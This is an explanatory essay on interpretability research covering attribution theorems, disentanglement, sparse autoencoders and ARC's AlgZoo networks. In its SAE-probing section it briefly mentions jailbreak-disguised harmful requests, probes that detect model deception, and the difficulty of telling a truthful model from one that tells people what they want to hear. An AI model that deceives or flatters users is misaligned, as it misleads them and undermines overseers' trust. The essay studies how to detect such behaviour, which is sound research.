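These disagreements are hard to settle because "matter" has several meanings. In the example of *S* = min(*x*, 1), the gradient is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1. Both are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of changing the pixel slightly, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of replacing it with a blank.

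In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that mixing up such meanings can lead to serious errors. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the original sanity checks. The theorem covers methods whose values add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input, and which treat features separately when the model does. Integrated Gradients and the popular SHAP are two such methods.

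Two models with a single input, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 4*x* − 3*x*², show the difficulty. At *x* = 1, both outputs are 1 higher than at a baseline of 0, so these methods give the input an importance of 1 in both models. But the slope there is 1 for *f* and −2 for *g*. If the output is an applicant's chance of getting a loan, raising the input slightly helps the applicant under *f* and hurts them under *g*, and the importance score doesn't distinguish the two. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for sufficiently flexible models, such as ordinary neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions of this sort. They advise stating the question exactly and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs.

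Another meaning concerns the world outside the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model predicts *Y* from two measurements, *X₁* and *X₂*. *X₂* is unrelated to *Y*, and *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*. The best model adds the two and gets *Y* exactly. Suppose *Y* = 5 and *X₂* = 2, so *X₁* = 3. If somebody changes only the number entered for *X₂* from 2 to 4, the prediction rises from 5 to 7. But if *X₂* becomes 4 in the world, *X₁* falls to 1 and the prediction stays at 5.

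Everything about this model is known, so more experiments can't settle whether it uses *X₂*. Someone has to decide which kind of change the question is about. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem first and then design a method for it. They complain that researchers now often let the method define the problem.

So experiment exposed the confusion about "matter", and definitions and theorems did most to divide it into answerable questions. Practice has only partly caught up. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases, includes the weight test as a routine check. With a random final classifier, the pixel rankings still had a correlation of 0.75 with the original rankings for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and 0.39 for GradCAM. The paper usefully warns readers to interpret the SmoothGrad maps accordingly. But *Explaining AI-Image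 Detection* (2026) points out that papers on detecting AI-generated images typically still show a few maps as illustrations, so readers can't tell whether the maps are informative.

### One coordinate for each factor

Disentanglement research tried to build networks whose representations would be easy to read from the start. Suppose a few *factors of variation*, such as an object's shape, size and colour, fully determine each image in a set. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate tracks one factor, so changing only the object's size changes only one coordinate. Researchers wanted networks to learn such representations unsupervised, meaning from the images alone.

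Most of them used variational autoencoders. An encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the list. The best-known version, the β-VAE, learns by maximising

(quality of the rebuilt image) − β × (distance of the code from independent Gaussians)

A Gaussian is a bell curve. Setting β above 1 adds pressure for the coordinates to be independent of one another. Researchers hoped that independent coordinates would turn out to be the real factors.

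Researchers had no agreed definition of disentanglement, so they came up with their own measures. All of these measures require knowing the true factors, which is possible for artificial images.

| Measure | What gets a high score |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | a simple classifier can tell from the coordinates which factor the experimenter held fixed |
| FactorVAE | the coordinate that varies least reveals which factor the experimenter held fixed |
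| Modularity | each coordinate depends on at most one factor |
| DCI Disentanglement | each coordinate helps to predict only one factor |
| Mutual Information Gap (MIG) | one coordinate has much more information about a factor than the next best does |
| SAP | one coordinate predicts a factor much better than the next best does |

These metrics do not all measure the same thing. Suppose a network stores size in two identical coordinates and brightness in a third. Each coordinate concerns a single factor, so the network's DCI score is a perfect 1. Its MIG score is only 1/2, because for size the gap between the best and second-best coordinates is zero. Another network puts both factors into one coordinate, writing size 2 and brightness 3 as the number 23. That coordinate has all the information about both factors and no other coordinate has any, so the network's MIG score is 1, but its DCI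 score is 0.

### More than 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested six methods on seven data sets and scored the results with the six measures above. They ran each method at six strengths of its extra pressure, with 50 random starting points at each strength. The resulting 6 × 7 × 6 × 50 = 12,600 models took about two and a half years of computing on a single graphics processor.

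No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point, so a run with a bad setting could beat a run with a good one by luck.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. When they chose settings using one measure on one data set, then applied them to different data with a different measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 54.9% of trials, barely better than chance. They found no evidence that models with higher disentanglement scores reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples, though they cautioned that their models were not reliably disentangled to begin with.

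A longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven measures. Most measures were correlated, strongly on some data sets and mildly on others. But which of two models is better can depend on the definition of disentanglement. In one pair that looked about equally disentangled, the first model scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33) and the second scored higher on DCI (0.94 against 0.77).

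### Rotating two Gaussians

The study also contains a proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data. Its main idea is clear from two factors. Let *z₁* be size and *z₂* brightness, and suppose they are independent, each following a standard Gaussian (one with mean 0 and variance 1). Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

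u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The probability density of a pair (*z₁*, *z₂*) is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The joint density depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so *u₁* and *u₂* are also independent standard Gaussians. But they are completely entangled with the original factors. Increasing size by 1 while brightness stays the same raises both *u₁* and *u₂* by about 0.71.

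A decoder that builds images from size and brightness can be converted into one that builds them from *u₁* and *u₂* by adding a first step that undoes the rotation. The two decoders produce the same images with exactly the same frequencies, so no method that uses only the images can determine which pair of numbers generated them, even with unlimited data.

The full theorem applies to any independent factors with a continuous distribution. The proof stretches each factor into a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians, and then undoes the stretching. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so there are infinitely many equally good but entangled alternatives.

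The theorem leaves open whether the methods could work in practice. Real images have structure, and networks learn some functions more easily than others, which might have been enough to favour the right factors. The experiments showed that, in these methods, it wasn't reliably enough. Without the theorem, someone could have looked at the 12,600 disappointing models and concluded that a new method would work. The theorem showed that the missing piece was an assumption, without which "the factors behind these images" has no definite meaning. Latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary raise a similar problem, since different dictionaries can describe the same activations.

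This case therefore gives the optimistic view little support. The experiments showed how unreliable the methods were, but a theorem resolved the confusion. Much of the theorem was also old. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown mixture. Locatello and colleagues cite it and describe their result as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. They added an explicit way to construct completely entangled alternatives.

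### What extra information can do

Later researchers mostly asked about *identifiability*, that is, under what assumptions and how precisely the data determine the hidden factors. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) says that identifiability has to be restored with extra structure. The usual structure is an auxiliary variable, such as the time of each observation or the experimental condition.

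The rotation example shows how this helps. Suppose the images come from two periods. In the first, size and brightness both have variance 1, as before. In the second, size has variance 4 and brightness still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated coordinates, which is zero if they are independent, is

Cov(u₁, u₂) = (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2

This is 0 in the first period but 1.5 in the second. Size and brightness are independent in both periods, but the rotated coordinates are dependent in the second, so the data can now rule out the rotation. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) likewise describes the auxiliary variable as breaking a rotational symmetry.

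Hyvärinen and colleagues proved a result of this kind for nonlinear mixtures in 2019, and Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues extended it to variational autoencoders in 2020. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that the data determine the factors, except for their order and a separate rescaling or bending of each one, if the auxiliary variable changes the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes another approach, which restricts the mechanisms that can operate on the factors. Researchers can now say what would count as recovering the factors, which they couldn't do when the goal was simply a disentangled representation.

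But somebody still has to check whether the assumptions hold. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, did this with a "light tunnel" containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and some light sensors. The experimenters set the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they know the five values a method should recover. They tested one method from each of three families that use extra information, such as data from before and after an intervention. None consistently recovered these values.

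An ordinary network trained with the right answers could read the settings off the images, so the images did contain that information. One method did fairly well on simulated images, where its factors had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones, but on real images this fell to 0.29. Gamella and colleagues think noise is the main reason. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but a real light source flickers and a real camera adds random errors. Researchers can work out in theory what follows from that assumption, but they needed an experiment to find out how badly the method does when the assumption is false.

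## Sparse autoencoders and the search for features

Disentanglement researchers tried to build networks with one coordinate for each factor behind the data, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is applied to a network that already exists. Researchers train it on the network's activations and hope that its dictionary will list the properties the network distinguishes. As before, nobody has the right answers to check the result against, but researchers can now also assume that networks make heavy use of superposition. If they do, each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a much larger set, and a program can at least search for short sums.

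Much of the interpretability community has worked on sparse autoencoders since 2023. If experiments alone could establish what a feature is, this work would probably have done so.

### The method and its scale

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the activation it receives. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a list of latent values *f*, and a decoder turns that list into a reconstruction *x̂*:

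f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a ReLU or something similar, so latent values are never negative. Each column of *W_dec* is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding latent value is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a number λ that the experimenter chooses. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

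To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher reads texts that activate it. Doing this for every latent in a dictionary would take too long, so language models do most of the work. One model writes a description of the latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found readable latents in a small transformer. The following year, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, some with about a million latents.

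Many researchers hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which might let people check claims such as "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that these hopes seem to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition and that SAEs can find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the units on such a list "canonical" in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Canonical units would be unique, complete as a set, and impossible to break into smaller ones.

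By the two measures in the loss, the work went well. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, including these four:

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error fell by 58% from the smallest dictionary to the largest, while the number of active latents rose only slightly. But when researchers compared the latents, they found several anomalies that were not visible in these numbers.

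### Splitting and absorption

Early on, Bricken and colleagues noticed one of these anomalies, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE had a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

Splitting may be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They point out that whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose. But if both descriptions are acceptable, it is hard to say how many features the model has for the letter L.

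Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues compared a dictionary of 1,536 latents with one of 768 and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. Adding latents that did have a close counterpart tended to increase it, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

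Absorption is a more serious problem than an incomplete list of features. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to detect words starting with "S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though a linear probe could read the first letter of "short" from the same activations and the model could spell the word. A different latent, active on "short" and its variants, supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction matched the probe's only weakly, but its value was about five times as high, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the usual latent would have.

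To check whether the model depended on the "short" latent, the researchers ablated it, and this ablation had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

A small example shows why training produces such gaps. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" activates both by 1. An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs the activation perfectly, with latent values that add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Since the penalty is λ times the sum of the latent values, using the single latent lowers it from 2λ to about 1.41λ whenever "short" appears. The "starts with S" latent then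 stays at zero on "short" but works normally on other words.

Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE absorbed the more general one. The researchers then looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models and found it in every one. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

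Experiment deserves much of the credit for this useful discovery. The researchers noticed a strange gap in a real SAE, reproduced it in a toy model and proved why it occurs. But they could recognise the gap only because it is easy to check which words start with S. No comparable check exists for a latent that seems to detect deception, so a gap there might go unnoticed.

### Latents that break into other latents

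The same arithmetic applies to independent properties. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information, and it no longer has a latent for "blue".

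To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in the first SAE's GPT-2 dictionary. It learned to reconstruct each direction from a few of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the meta-latents, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

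The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the dictionary's directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. The experiment also doesn't show that "scientist" is more basic to GPT-2 than "Einstein", because the experimenters chose the second SAE's size and sparsity constraint, just as they had for the first, and its meta-latents might break up in turn. The result counts against the idea that latents in a large dictionary are indivisible, but it doesn't identify the indivisible units. Leask and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

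Their results make it hard to believe that a larger dictionary would be the canonical one. Small dictionaries leave out some features, while large ones have more room for combinations of features. They conclude that the choice of size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task. However, they studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all far smaller than those for Claude or GPT-4.

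### A different dictionary each time

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If SAEs discover a network's true features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs up the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by both its encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.)

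SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. After the researchers trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, on average about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents looked sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its nearest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

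Earlier results had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to the smaller dictionaries in earlier work and partly to the type of SAE. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK ones. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

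Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the disagreement seem less worrying in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

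The unstable latents were not just noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some features in artificial data occupy a space of several dimensions, and that SAEs with different seeds recover the same space but divide it up differently. If a feature occupies a plane, for example, one SAE might describe the plane with two directions at right angles, and another with the same two directions turned by 45 degrees. Their latents wouldn't match, even though they describe the same plane. This is similar to the problem with rotated Gaussians in disentanglement, where the data don't determine which coordinates to use.

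This is some of the best evidence in the episode for the optimistic view, because repeated experiments suggested a better question, which is whether a space recurs even when its individual latents do not. But the idea that a feature might need several directions was not new. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues had reported a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose combined activations for the days of the week form a circle.

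### Readable latents in untrained networks

Good descriptions seemed to be evidence that SAEs had found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by randomising models' weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps.

Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both trained and randomised, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. In many cases, the latents from randomised models had auto-interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a control condition, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the model had no consistent input. The scores then fell to about chance.

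The control suggests that readable latents can come from differences between the input words. In an ordinary randomised model, every occurrence of a word starts out as the same list of numbers, and layers of random weights don't necessarily destroy the differences between words. An SAE can therefore have a latent that is active on a single word, which makes it very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, as one would expect of more abstract properties, but not in randomised models.

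So the SAEs did differ, but the standard score didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture things that trained models have learned, but a high average score isn't enough to show it.

### What the scores could measure

Researchers judged new SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Testing whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features requires data whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such data by choosing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents.

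In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Missing the rarest is understandable, since they occurred only a few times in a million samples. But nobody could have predicted from the explained variance that the TopK SAE would recover about five times as many features as the others.

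When all features were equally common, the contrast was even greater. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE was random. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and training could not change them. In another, the "soft-frozen" version, training could move each direction only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. Their headline comparison covers reconstruction and three other common tests:

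| Test | Normal SAE | Version with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers make SAEs look a little worse than they are. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to it, which leaves room for plenty of learning. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts from at least 0.72 to about 0.6, so training the dictionary clearly helps. But detecting concepts worked about as well with fixed random directions, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a concept by chance.

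Researchers could not tell from better scores whether they had worked out what a feature is, because the loss does not define one. The loss is lower for accurate sums with fewer terms. If the true features are "blue" and "square", the arithmetic above gives a lower loss to a dictionary that includes "blue square", so further optimisation can move an SAE away from the right answer. If the true feature is a plane, many dictionaries may score equally well.

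Researchers also cannot settle the matter by checking whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* is one of the papers that trained SAEs on the model's outputs for this reason. This is a sensible way to stop an SAE from using latents on things the model ignores. But two dictionaries that reconstruct an activation equally well will produce the same output, so the sparsity penalty will again decide between them.

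Whether "blue square" is a feature could depend on whether later layers respond to the combination as a unit, or on what a person wants to do with the dictionary. Researchers would need different experiments to apply each definition, and they could not choose between the definitions by running more SAEs through the usual tests.

### Tests on practical tasks

Some researchers asked whether SAEs do anything useful that other methods can't, which let them avoid the question of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help train better probes. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust than one that uses raw activations.

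They collected 113 data sets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and picks the one that does best on held-out examples. They checked whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options improved the final result. This is a fairer test than comparing the best of many SAEs with a single rival, because the best of many will sometimes win by luck.

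With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the number of examples or making one answer much rarer than the other, but SAE probes still brought no average improvement. They also didn't beat an ordinary probe when some training labels were wrong. On eight data sets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse.

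Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAE probes on one task that matters for safety, detecting whether a user intends harm (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). They used Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples of harmful and harmless requests. They also added difficult cases, such as harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests to count the words in a harmful text. A further 3,850 examples came from different sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team expected SAE probes to have an advantage on these unfamiliar examples, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have fewer ways to fit irrelevant details.

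| Probe | Training examples | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe on the activations | almost perfect | almost perfect |
| Single SAE latent | poor fit | much worse than the dense probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | good fit | distinctly worse than the dense probe |

The team suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat, so they continued training them on conversations. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score (where 1 is perfect) by only 0.0018 on familiar test examples, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction was apparently missing some information necessary for accurate probing.

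Smith and colleagues could not say why the latents did so badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE might be working correctly while the dense probe combines many smaller clues. Or the concept may be there and the SAE failed to find it. To tell which, they would need to know the model's concepts, which SAEs were meant to reveal.

The team decided to "deprioritise" basic research on SAEs as part of a wider change of strategy. Besides the experiment, they cited absorption, other groups' disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and the shortage of convincing successes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had likewise found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deception. The team speculated that the field as a whole had put too much effort into SAEs, but said they would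 keep using them as one tool among others.

Kantamneni's study and DeepMind's are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic got a somewhat better result for SAEs when detecting misuse related to biology. Their SAE probes had a slight advantage because they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes did not consistently beat another type of probe that also uses the whole prompt. The evidence seems fairly strong that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting a property when labelled examples of it are available.

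### Did the tests measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, who had helped to develop methods based on SAEs, objected that the probing tests really examined a broader assumption rather than SAEs themselves. The assumption was that classifiers work better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, Marks argued, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a dense one. If the assumption is false, the results count against the usefulness of interpretability in general.

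DeepMind's team partly conceded this, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But one of them replied that the size of the gap still mattered, and that a result close to the dense probe's would have been acceptable. Marks's objection also doesn't explain the loss of information in the reconstruction, which is a defect of the SAE whether or not sparse classifiers are a good idea.

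A second reply is that the defects can be repaired. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced, have several dictionaries nested inside one another, and each has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If "starts with S" is in a small dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one, the small dictionary can't use the "short" latent, so the "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short" too. Smith and colleagues thought this relatively minor change had made substantial progress on both absorption and composition.

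This is a good example of researchers finding a fault, understanding its cause and designing a remedy, but it doesn't establish that the remaining latents are the true features. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. That data had no general and specific features of the kind that cause absorption, so it didn't test what Matryoshka SAEs do best. But the result shows that an SAE can be better in one respect and still have most of the dictionary wrong.

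The third reply is perhaps the most persuasive. A probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for, while an SAE can turn up something unexpected. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions, and the researchers might never have noticed. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at which ordinary texts most strongly activated a linear probe, though the readable list of candidates that an SAE provides is still convenient.

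Marks thought that discovery accounted for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He was more interested in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguish a model that tells people what it believes from one that tells them what they want to hear. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues had used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks accepted this as a reason to be less confident that the method would work on harder problems.

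None of these uses requires the latents to be canonical. In the same discussion, another commenter compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups that need not be the only correct ones. Marks agreed and said he had always treated SAEs that way. He added that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate list of a model's features probably did need to revise their views substantially.

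### The search in late 2026

SAE research has continued, but several 2026 papers are about whether the dictionaries can be trusted. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random SAEs as a baseline that new designs should clearly beat, and describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built the SynthSAEBench benchmark from artificial data with known features and more realistic correlations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE can work well without reproducible features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes another unit, the "atomic interpretable unit", and uses it to look for latents that are redundant or still respond to several unrelated things.

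Researchers now know much more about what SAEs do than they did in 2023. They can explain why a latent fails to respond to an obvious example, and they know that a readable description may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. They also have good reasons to doubt that there is a single right dictionary size. This knowledge came from experiments, usually combined with a toy model or a short calculation.

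But the experiments have not produced an agreed definition of a feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing its size to suit the task. This is good practical advice, and it lets people use SAEs without deciding what the network's own units are. Researchers who still want to find those units could try parameter decomposition, a proposed alternative that divides up a network's weights instead of its activations.

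## Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Like large language models, some networks whose parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) would fit on a single page are hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical ways to explain what neural networks do, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 parameters but failed.

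ARC released AlgZoo after the debate over whether interpretability should be ambitious or pragmatic. ARC thinks the ambitious side has spent too much time partially understanding enormous models and not enough time fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should presumably be able to understand the AlgZoo networks first.

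### The second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.0, such a network should pick the second position, which holds 1.2. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with *d* neurons starts with a list *h* of *d* zeros and updates it with each new input *x*:

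new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

After the last input, a third table of weights turns *h* into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. With *d* neurons and *n* inputs, the three tables contain *d*² + *d* + *nd* weights, so a network with two neurons and two inputs has 10 parameters.

The 10-parameter network's task is easy, because the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC found weights that do this perfectly. For inputs *x₀* and *x₁*, one neuron computes ReLU(*x₁* − *x₀*) and the other computes ReLU(*x₀* − *x₁*). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals *x₁* − *x₀*, and the score for the second position is its negative. For inputs of 0.5 and 2, the scores are 1.5 and −1.5, so the network correctly picks the first position.

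The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Its second score minus its first is always *a₀x₀* − *a₁x₁*, where *a₀* and *a₁* are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. This divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the difference between *a₀* and *a₁* can't cause a wrong answer. The other two lie along the line *x₀* = *x₁*, where the answers are perfect only if *a₀* and *a₁* are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from *x₀* = *x₁*, and it gives wrong answers for inputs between the two lines. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian that makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so about 1/(2π × 2,048) of them, or 1 in 13,000, fall between the lines. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

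The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Nobody could check its regions one by one, because each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns (though many of these may never occur). ARC instead looked for neurons with recognisable jobs, and found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if there has been no positive number. After rounding the weights, their updates are:

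new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum *n₂* + *n₄* is the old maximum. Neuron 2 stores it, while neuron 4 stores the amount by which the new number exceeds it. For the sequence above, the two neurons take these values:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 measures how far the newest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-newest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-newest. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum is then the second-largest number, so these quantities are clearly useful for the task.

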